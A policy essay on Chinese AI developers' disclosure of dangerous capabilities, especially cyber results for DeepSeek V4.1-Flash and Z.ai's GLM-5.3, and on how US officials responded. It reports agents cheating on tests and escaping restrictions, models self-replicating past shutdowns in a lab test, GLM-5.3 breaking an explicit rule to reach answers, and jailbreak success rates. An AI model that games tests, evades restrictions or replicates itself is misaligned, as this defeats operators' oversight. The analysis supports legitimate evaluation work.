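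Agents also looked for ways to cheat during testing, even after DeepSeek cut off internet access and removed files that might contain answers. In CyberGym, some took apart core packages of the Ubuntu operating system to look for vulnerabilities. DeepSeek urged other researchers to prioritize detecting this behavior.

DeepSeek also noted that its model was starting to construct its own training tasks, although the ability was "far from perfect", and presented this as an improvement to its data pipeline. An American developer might have discussed it in a safety report, because METR counts AI research among the autonomy-related abilities that developers' safety policies track.

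None of this amounts to a dangerous-capability evaluation. DeepSeek did not say how often agents got past their restrictions, or what they could have done on a less protected machine. It published cyber scores without estimating how much the model would help a criminal. But it also published raw facts that it could easily have left out, and that an official could quote as evidence that its models were hard to control.

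DeepSeek's evaluation plan covers biology only through GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which contain difficult academic questions from many subjects. DeepSeek listed no test of pathogens, laboratory work or weapons. It did say that the model lagged behind larger ones on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge. This is weak evidence that the model would be less useful in a laboratory than its coding scores suggest.

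#### What changed between the two models

American pressure rose between the releases of V4 and V4.1-Flash, with talk of sanctions on Moonshot in July and new accusations of distillation in September. DeepSeek still published cyber scores for the new model and the old ones in the same table. This contradicts the predictions that developers afraid of Washington hide cyber scores and that they say less as scrutiny rises.

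It fits better with the idea that a developer loses little by publishing what outsiders have already shown. CAISI had published a hacking score for V4 Pro in May, so officials already knew that DeepSeek's models could do some of this work. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July had also made it normal to report a Chinese model's cyber skill.

But competition explains the change at least as well. Z.ai had just drawn attention to its cyber abilities, and DeepSeek had a cheaper model with slightly better scores. Fear of export controls may have influenced the decision somewhat, but commercial pride evidently influenced it more.

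### What DeepSeek discloses about its chips

Disclosure of training hardware is a useful comparison because it bears directly on export controls. If DeepSeek said it had trained on a restricted chip, officials would ask how the company got it, without having to reason about hypothetical misuse.

DeepSeek once published specific figures on the computing power it used. In the V3 report, it said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the original US rules, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. That works out to about 1,361 hours, or 57 days, if every chip ran throughout.

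DeepSeek continued to give details about its hardware during the scrutiny of 2025. In material accompanying the Nature paper, it said it had trained R1 on 512 H800s and had used A100s for earlier experiments with a smaller model. It confirmed its use of A100s five months after the House committee had cited its access to them as evidence against it.

By 2026 DeepSeek had changed how it advertised efficiency. V3's abstract gave the chip model and the total training time, but the abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* gives neither. DeepSeek instead reports that, with very long inputs, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation and 10% of the working memory that one of its earlier models needed. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives memory use in bytes. Customers can use these figures to estimate running costs, but an investigator can't use them to work out how many chips DeepSeek has.

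DeepSeek says in the infrastructure chapter of its V4 report that it validated one technique on "NVIDIA GPUs and HUAWEI Ascend NPUs", but it does not name a particular Nvidia chip. Huawei is on the Entity List, so DeepSeek was willing to name at least one politically awkward company.

The timing suggests US controls may have influenced the change. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, three months after the committee's chairman had cited V3's chip hours against Nvidia and two months after a US official made the allegation about Blackwell chips. A lawyer aware of both events would probably have advised DeepSeek not to publish another chip count.

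There are less suspicious explanations for why DeepSeek's abstracts became less specific about chips. Training cost was news in early 2025 because V3 and R1 seemed so cheap. By 2026 many customers wanted agents that work for hours on long documents, and they cared more about the cost of running the model than the cost of training it. Competitors can also learn something from a chip count. Still, if US controls have changed what DeepSeek publishes, the change shows in what it says about hardware, since it became more open about hacking during the same months.

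### Outside tests of Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot released its Kimi K2.5 model without a safety evaluation, and outside researchers supplied one. SaferAI, a non-profit, did similar work on Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by only a few months in tests of cyber and biology skills, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

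In CAISI's earlier tests, GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when it was working as an agent and nobody had mentioned a criminal purpose. SaferAI's result is compatible with this if its tasks were more like the agent tasks, where the model had no obvious reason to suspect the user.

The biology result matters more here because SaferAI compared what the models could do, while CAISI had not checked whether GLM-5.2's biology answers were right. Being a few months behind on a set of tasks doesn't show that a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help. But the result makes it harder to argue that Chinese models are too weak for their developers to have anything to report about biology.

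SaferAI also did this without access to Z.ai's staff or computers. Z.ai could have run comparable tests itself, and probably more cheaply.

#### Z.ai's framework

In November 2026, Z.ai published a framework for managing these risks in open-weight models, written with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. These cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

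Tse and colleagues' central argument is that a developer can't watch for abuse, block users or withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. They therefore want pre-release tests to trigger action at a lower capability level for open-weight models than for closed ones.

They say less about autonomy. Their list of risks specific to open-weight models leaves out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing the weights increases that risk. They also think misuse of the largest models will mostly come from well-resourced groups, since running and modifying such models takes a lot of computing power.

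The framework sets out procedures and does not assess any GLM model. But three Z.ai employees put their names to it, and it treats biological and cyber misuse as serious risks. That makes it less plausible that Z.ai is silent because everyone there considers catastrophe too far-fetched to test for.

Z.ai's openness also slightly supports the prediction that blacklisted firms will be franker, since it is the only one of the four developers on the Entity List. But Z.ai had been on the list for 17 months when it released GLM-5.2 without any results for cyber ability or safeguards. Its legal position did not change between June and August 2026, so the listing alone can't explain why it began discussing dangerous capabilities when it did.

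### What Chinese institutes have published

Chinese research institutes have published far more about the dangers of Chinese models than the models' developers have. Their reports help test whether Beijing suppresses this kind of information and give some indication of how Washington reacts to it.

#### Shanghai AI Lab in 2025

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published tests of 18 models, eight of them from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents.

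No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The lab also found that newer models scored worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

Its biology tests were close to what a developer would need for a frank self-report. In one, models had to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, because a model that can do this might help a novice fix a failed experiment. Others measured the models' hazardous knowledge and how often they refused to share it. Based on these results, the lab could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models.

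A Chinese institution had published a worrying but tentative biology result on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. About nine months later, the House select committee proposed blacklisting DeepSeek, but it cited no biology tests and did not propose blacklisting Alibaba.

This is some evidence against the claim that American officials would seize on any admission about biology, but it is limited. The committee may not have known about the tests, and "we could not rule out" is easier to ignore than a clear finding. The lab also tested American models, so the result didn't single out China. Officials might react very differently if a developer reported that its own model had given real help with a virus.

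#### The 2026 update

Shanghai AI Lab updated the work in February 2026 and tested newer models, including ones from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The update covered five areas this time, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion.

The lab gave four reasons for the update: more capable models, the spread of agents, better methods of assessing risk and the growing use of open-weight models. None explains why it left out biology, and more capable models would make biology testing more urgent. The lab may have had no new biology results ready. Political sensitivity is also possible, but it fits less well with the fact that the lab dropped collusion too and kept its earlier biology tests in the table that describes the overall programme.

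The lab expanded its test of cyberattacks on realistic networks to 32 environments. The models had limited success, and the lab concluded that the threat of advanced autonomous attacks remained low. But five months later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

The self-replication test comes closest to what people fear when they talk about losing control of AI. The lab put each model in charge of a service on a computer cluster and told it to keep the service available. An automated process kept shutting down copies of the service. The lab then recorded how far the model got:

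1. It noticed that the number of copies was falling.
2. It decided to counteract this.
3. It launched at least one new copy.
4. It set up a separate service outside the reach of the shutdowns.

The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 launched a new copy in 90% of attempts and completed the last step, setting up a separate service, in 50%. Of the 21 model variants, only a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better at the last step, at 70%. DeepSeek's R1 launched a copy in 20% of attempts and never completed the last step.

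The result is less worrying than it sounds, because the lab had ordered the models to keep the service running and creating a new copy was a reasonable way to do that. The models also had permission to create copies on the cluster. A model that escaped its operators' control would have to obtain computers and permissions that nobody had given it. The greater concern is that V3 created too many copies, exceeding three in 80% of attempts.

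#### Tests by a state-affiliated institute

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry and is central to China's AI standards and safety testing. In November 2025 it published a security assessment of 15 open-source coding models, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

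People without expert knowledge got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. CAICT warned that such models could make large, automated cyberattacks possible.

Nine of the 15 models came from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, but CAICT mostly didn't say which model got which result, according to ChinAI. Only four models received one of the two lowest risk ratings, so at least five of Alibaba's must have been rated medium or high risk. The results don't show whether any model from Z.ai or DeepSeek was rated that high, because either company's models could all have been among those four.

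Leaving out the names makes it harder for US officials to use the results against a particular company. It also protects the companies from Chinese customers, investors and regulators. CAICT depends on companies to volunteer their models for its tests, and they would be less willing if it published embarrassing results under their names. It invited companies to register for its 2026 round, with tests in June and July followed by certificates and public results. A certificate would presumably appeal most to companies that expect to do well.

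CAICT did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks in the long safety report it published at the same time. The newsletter described this as surprising because CAICT's president had publicly stressed the importance of these risks.

### How well the other explanations fit

The rival explanations are easier to judge when cyber, biology and autonomy are considered separately, because DeepSeek has been much more open about some of these than others.

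#### No tests were run

This explanation is now clearly wrong for cyber, because DeepSeek ran three cyber benchmarks on V4.1-Flash and published the scores. It remains the simplest explanation for biology. None of the four Chinese developers seems to have published a test of biological misuse, and the press report about DeepSeek doesn't say whether its evaluation included one.

A developer may also leave testing for dangerous capabilities to institutes such as Shanghai AI Lab. It would then learn its model's results at the same time as everyone else, and would have no findings of its own to withhold.

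#### Chinese rules reward content compliance

CAICT observed that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on domestic laws, policies and values. It took the Chinese approach when it and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, examined R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning involved "sensitive categories".

This explains which tests a Chinese company is likely to pay for better than it explains what the company publishes. A developer that had passed demanding content tests would have a good result to report, yet the V4 report's table of contents has no section even on those. Developers may regard passing as a condition of doing business in China, of little interest to foreign readers.

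#### Beijing prefers to keep risk information confidential

Chinese authorities do discuss the risks publicly. The internet regulator kept its warning about self-replicating AI when it updated its safety framework, according to Chang and Hsiao. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government called risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent".

Chinese publications have gaps around AI and biology, but there is no general taboo on the subject. The white paper's section on biological weapons doesn't mention AI, CAICT left the subject out the same month, and Shanghai AI Lab left it out of its February update. *AI Safety in China #24* suggests a simpler explanation for the white paper than an official preference for silence: China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety and may have wanted to draw attention to it. The newsletter also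 describes a Chinese dean's essay on AI-enabled bioterrorism and a report, from a conference that the internet regulator organises, that discusses the misuse of AI for biological weapons.

According to Tse and colleagues, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, recommends stronger rules and responsibilities for disclosing risks in open-source models. The recommendation might mean only that developers should tell users about known flaws. Even so, a developer that published a careful warning could claim to be following official advice.

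The confidentiality explanation works better in a narrower form. Chinese institutions seem comfortable discussing risks in general and publishing results for many models at once, but they are more cautious when a bad result would embarrass one named company. Shanghai AI Lab is an exception because it published results by name.

#### Computing power and staff are short

If this explanation is right, developers will run cheap tests and skip expensive ones. Studies of whether a model helps novices in the laboratory are expensive. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledged that it lacked such studies in some areas and had to rely on benchmarks instead.

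Testing a model on a set of virology questions takes a large developer very little computing power. DeepSeek reported 19 lines of results for V4.1-Flash, including tests of chart reading and office automation, and it trains agents in millions of separate test environments running at the same time. A virology test would have added little to its computing load, though the company might have needed a biologist to choose the questions and interpret the answers.

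A shortage of qualified staff is therefore a more plausible explanation than a shortage of chips. It would also explain why DeepSeek's comments on dangerous behaviour appear in passages written for engineers, since the people who noticed agents attacking their environment were those who had to repair it.

#### Publication brings no commercial gain

The record best fits the explanation that DeepSeek publishes findings about its models' capabilities and safety when it benefits from doing so. It published cyber scores that make its model attractive to programmers and security companies. It described agents breaking out of their restrictions while explaining how well its infrastructure copes with them. It published a safety assessment of R1 when it stood to gain a paper in Nature. It has published nothing about biological misuse, where results might put customers off but would not attract any.

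Sarah Sun's point that American companies publish risk reports partly to raise money also supports this. If she is right, publishing the same report could help an American company raise money but cost a Chinese company money, even if the US had no export controls.

The commercial explanation is hard to test, because almost any decision to publish or withhold can look commercially useful afterwards. If DeepSeek had left out the cyber scores, someone could have said it did so to avoid frightening customers. A fairer test would be to predict what the next report will contain. If commercial gain is the main reason, DeepSeek should keep publishing cyber scores as long as customers want them, even if the US blacklists a competitor for its cyber abilities.

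#### What remains for fear of US controls

Fear of US controls fits the silence about biology and the change in how DeepSeek's abstracts describe its efficiency, but not the publication of cyber scores in September 2026 or the remarks about badly behaved agents. A defender could reasonably argue that DeepSeek fears a biology report much more than a cyber report, since cyber scores are now common and biology would be new. But that explanation is much narrower than the original claim about dangerous capabilities in general.

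### Why the documents cannot settle the motive

Suppose someone at DeepSeek wrote a chapter on biological risks for the V4.1-Flash report and a lawyer removed it because of the Entity List. The published report would be identical if a manager had removed the chapter to please a regulator, or if nobody had thought of writing one. Readers can't tell these possibilities apart by reading more technical reports, because the evidence that could distinguish them isn't published.

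The best evidence would come from people who took part in decisions about what to publish, or from drafts that show what they removed and why. A comparison with developers outside China, such as small European companies that release open weights, would also help. These companies have no reason to fear the Entity List, but they have many of the same problems with staff, money and customers. If they publish just as little about biology, US export controls are probably not the main reason that Chinese developers publish so little. If they regularly publish biology tests and Chinese developers with similar resources do not, the explanation has to involve something particular to China, although that could be the Chinese government's influence as easily as the US government's.

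## Z.ai's public warning about GLM-5.3 and what followed

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced a new model, GLM-5.3, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Chinese developer had tested for this capability and published the result. The response from US officials is the closest thing to a direct test of whether disclosing a dangerous capability leads to restrictions, though Z.ai had less to fear from restrictions than most of its competitors.

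### What Z.ai disclosed

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that as it scaled up this stage, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

Z.ai published scores on three cyber tests. In CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, a model reviews code, looks for a security flaw and confirms that it is real. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure how well a model turns flaws into working attacks. ExploitBench, which British and American officials had used to test Kimi K3 in July, covers 41 Chrome flaws, and ExploitGym has 869 tasks.

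| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 130 tasks | 39 tasks | 70 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

On these figures, GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at finding flaws but was well behind them at exploiting those flaws. A Reuters report from launch day, published in The Standard as *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, attributes the Fable 5 scores to Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Reuters also noted that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results.

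The ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are identical to those from the British and American test in July, so Z.ai probably took them from there. Z.ai ran ExploitGym itself on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, and published how well its two Chinese competitors' models could build attacks. Moonshot and Alibaba could not have prevented this by keeping quiet about their own tests.

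Z.ai called the new abilities "emergent". According to KrASIA, the company said it hadn't trained GLM-5.3 as a dedicated security model, and that the skills appeared as it trained the model in longer and more varied software environments. Axios, however, reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. Both accounts can be true, since a company can train for a skill and still be surprised by how fast it grows. But "emergent" makes the result sound more like an accident, which is a safer description to give an official who suspects a Chinese company of building a hacking tool on purpose.

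#### Who could use the model, and when

The two-week delay applied only to the weights. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 on launch day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme, which began with a small group of partners. The company said it had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

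Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. It released them on 28 August.

The delay probably cost Z.ai little, because it sold access throughout. The benefit to the public depended on what Z.ai and its partners could do in two weeks. They could fix some flaws in widely used software before attackers had the weights, but the screening and monitoring would protect only people who used the model through Z.ai's own service. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

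#### How many flaws the models found

Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws in open-source software. Press accounts differ on how serious these were. Axios reported that more than 1,000 were critical or high, while SiliconANGLE reported that about half were medium or higher. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. SemiAnalysis gives the same numbers and attributes them to Z.ai's blog.

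The figure of 1,097 is 45% of the total, which fits SiliconANGLE's "about half", so Axios probably overstated the severity by leaving out "medium".

At launch, about 2% of the flaws (53) were public. Z.ai was keeping the others confidential while it notified the software's maintainers. Security researchers normally do this, but it meant outsiders had to take nearly all of the count on trust.

#### Whether it was a first

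Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying the release of weights. He saw the move as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open-weight models. Wagner knows the field well, but his employer isn't a detached observer of Z.ai, since the two published a joint framework for open-weight models three months later.

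Wagner's claim is about the delay. Z.ai was not the first Chinese company to say it had a powerful hacking system. In June, the security company 360 claimed that its Tulongfeng system matched Mythos, also without independent verification. That claim advertised a security product, and Z.ai's warning partly did too. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. It launched an "Open Source Shield" programme to check selected projects for flaws, and added code-auditing functions to its programming product.

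Z.ai could also point out that in July the American company Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping.

### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after Z.ai released the weights and 34 days after the warning. CAISI called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date and estimated that it was about four months behind leading US systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

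Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to selected defenders. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

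These figures are much lower than the 54.4% that Z.ai reported on the same test because Z.ai's score gives credit for partial progress. They are still a large improvement for a Chinese model, since in July Kimi K3 had not completed an attack on any of the 41 flaws. But matching Mythos Preview did not put GLM-5.3 level with the best American models, because Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model.

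Anthropic also ran a harder internal test, in which a model has to take control of how a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

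Testers found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak. Anthropic got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple methods that failed against safeguarded Claude models. The model also refused none of the attack tasks set by Irregular, a security research firm.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has campaigned for tighter chip controls on China. Its main complaint, that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards, also favours its own business model of keeping its weights private and selling access. Fasano and colleagues did say that defenders could benefit from GLM-5.3's abilities too.

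Other testers agreed with Anthropic about the model's abilities. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages, and GLM-5.3 completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

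Z.ai therefore told the truth about GLM-5.3's ability to build attacks, but the model's CyberGym score is harder to interpret. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Z.ai had limited the model's internet access during CyberGym to prevent cheating, but the model could still use code it remembered from training. American models have the same problem, so the comparison between countries may still be fair.

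Irregular also tested for behaviour that Z.ai had not reported on. It explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. This is much less serious than a model copying itself to another server, but a model that breaks explicit rules to finish a task is harder to control. Irregular advised organisations to check for this behaviour before giving such a model more freedom.

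### The American response

By August 2026, Congress was already working on measures against Chinese AI companies. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that would have the government consider blacklisting or sanctioning companies that copied American models, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The same month, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China began jointly investigating American companies' use of Chinese models.

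Lawmakers were also worried about hacking a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In July, Andrew Garbarino, the Homeland Security Committee's chairman, said reports that a Chinese open-weight model had matched leading US systems at finding vulnerabilities were highly alarming, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

The most prominent American reply to Z.ai's warning came from OpenAI, a competitor. On 17 August, its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available. Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-source models.

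#### The September advisory

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, issued a joint advisory about Chinese AI companies. They named Z.ai along with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun.

The advisory alleged that the six companies had distilled US models, extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called this copying a "critical core" of how the companies developed their models. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is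 trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

The other five companies on this list had issued no warning like Z.ai's, so Z.ai's inclusion 25 days after its warning doesn't appear to be punishment, though an executive might see it that way. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes the charge as systematic copying, which has nothing to do with how well GLM-5.3 can hack. An advisory also doesn't restrict anyone's access to chips.

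#### The joint House report

The two House committees published the results of their investigation on 20 November. They had looked at where Chinese models came from, how developers trained them and how American companies obtained them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

In their foreword, Garbarino and the select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, used GLM-5.3 as their leading example of a dangerous cyber capability. They cited an unnamed American developer's finding that the model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That finding matches Anthropic's post. They also cited the government's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. They concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, according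 to the House Homeland Security Committee.

The chairmen made this case without mentioning Z.ai's own warning. Z.ai had said that the model's cyber abilities grew faster than it expected and that it could not control what people did with the weights, before releasing them. This was strong evidence for any lawmaker who wanted to show that a Chinese company had knowingly released a dangerous tool. The chairmen relied instead on an American company and an American government agency, which their readers were probably more inclined to believe.

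The committees also devoted a separate annex to Z.ai's relationship with the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. This fits an older pattern of US officials basing their case against the company on military ties.

DeepSeek had published strong cyber scores for its new model without a warning like Z.ai's, but the foreword mentioned it too. The chairmen described break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cited, the attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

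The committees made 12 recommendations. They wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also wanted to extend existing federal restrictions on DeepSeek to other Chinese developers.

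The committees' report also covered export controls. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) mentions "the usual stuff around chip controls" and a crackdown on distillation. Uren was more interested in the proposal to build up American open-weight models as an alternative for companies. He found the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" because it warned of dangers that ordinary tests might miss without making clear why this was a special problem with Chinese models.

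The committees have a practical reason to emphasize government purchasing. People can download Chinese models freely, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC in July that an outright ban might violate the First Amendment. Chan and Daniel Remler of CNAS both thought that purchasing rules and publishing testers' findings about the models' security would work better than a ban.

Most of these measures would affect Z.ai's competitors at least as much as Z.ai. Airbnb told the committees that it used Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its own model on one of Moonshot's. Alibaba and Moonshot could lose American users because of a report whose leading example of cyber danger was another company's model.

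The recommendations have no legal force until Congress or a government agency adopts them. Neither Uren, writing about a week after the report came out, nor Yeni Şafak mentions any new US restriction on Z.ai.

### What Z.ai and Beijing said

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings in October. Its clearest statement so far on the wider argument came at launch, when it said that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and needs an open shield as well.

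The framework that Z.ai published with Concordia AI in November comes closest to a later answer. It says, as critics of GLM-5.3 do, that a developer loses control of a model once the weights are out, but it doesn't discuss whether Z.ai should have released this one.

Beijing's reported reply that autumn was about copying. The commerce ministry doesn't seem to have mentioned GLM-5.3's cyber abilities or criticised Z.ai for publicising them. If Chinese authorities strongly disliked developers talking about dangerous capabilities, Z.ai's warning would have been an obvious occasion to show it. They may have complained in private, but Z.ai published a framework about catastrophic risks three months later, which would have been odd after a serious reprimand.

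### How much this counts against fear of US controls

Z.ai's warning contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which fear of Washington keeps all Chinese developers quiet about all dangerous capabilities. Z.ai ran the tests, got results it considered worrying, and published them anyway. It did so at a bad time, a few weeks after US officials raised the possibility of sanctions against Moonshot.

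But Z.ai was already on the Entity List. A supporter of the hypothesis could fairly say that the only company to issue a warning had already been punished. A similar warning from Moonshot or Alibaba would have been stronger evidence against it.

Z.ai also stood to profit from the warning. It announced the danger together with the product and a partner programme modelled on Anthropic's. A company in that position might disclose a danger even if it were quite worried about Washington, so we can infer little from the warning about how worried Z.ai was.

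The biggest gap in Z.ai's disclosure is that none of the 16 benchmarks in its model card tests whether GLM-5.3 could help someone grow a virus or whether it could copy itself to another machine. One of them, PostTrainBench, does test whether an AI agent can improve another model by training it, an ability that developers' safety policies often track. Z.ai listed GLM-5.3's score of 39.8 among the coding and office tasks without comment.

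So everything Z.ai did is consistent with a fear of US controls that applied only to biology. It is also consistent with Z.ai never having run a biology test, or having run one and found nothing.

#### Did the warning do any harm?

Z.ai's case is mild evidence against a different part of the hypothesis, the claim that publishing makes US restrictions more likely. The House investigation began four months before the warning, the September advisory was about copying, and the House chairmen used outside tests where they could have quoted the company.

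The warning might still have had an indirect effect. It was in the news for days, which may be why Anthropic and Irregular examined GLM-5.3 so closely. The chairmen could then cite a test that might never have existed if Z.ai had said nothing. This is hard to rule out for Anthropic but less likely for CAISI, which had published a report on GLM-5.2 within about a month of its release without any prompting from Z.ai. Z.ai would presumably have advertised GLM-5.3's benchmark scores anyway, giving testers plenty of reason to look.

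Even if the warning did no harm, other companies can't conclude much from that. If a warning like Z.ai's gave a developer a 50% chance of a new US restriction, nothing would happen half the time. In the earlier example of a developer weighing benefit against risk, an added risk of just three percentage points was enough to make silence worthwhile. At that level of risk, it would take about 100 such warnings to have a 95% chance of seeing even one company punished.

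An executive at another Chinese company could see Z.ai's experience as a reason to disclose dangerous capabilities or a reason to stay silent. Z.ai told the truth, and Commerce doesn't seem to have imposed any new restrictions on it. But three months later, its model was the leading example of cyber danger in a congressional report that called for banning Chinese models from government systems. That probably would have happened without the warning, but an executive who feared the same result would probably stay silent without proof that the warning had caused it.

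#### Whether other developers followed

DeepSeek came closest to issuing a similar warning when it published cyber scores for V4.1-Flash in September. But this was more of a boast than a warning, because DeepSeek did not describe the scores as worrying or announce a delay on safety grounds.

Moonshot and Alibaba don't seem to have made a similar disclosure, though a notice in Chinese could have escaped attention abroad. In Z.ai's ExploitGym tests, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of the 869 tasks within the longer time limit, compared with 70 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 26 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Because their models were worse at hacking, the two companies had less to warn about and a commercial reason not to draw attention to the subject.
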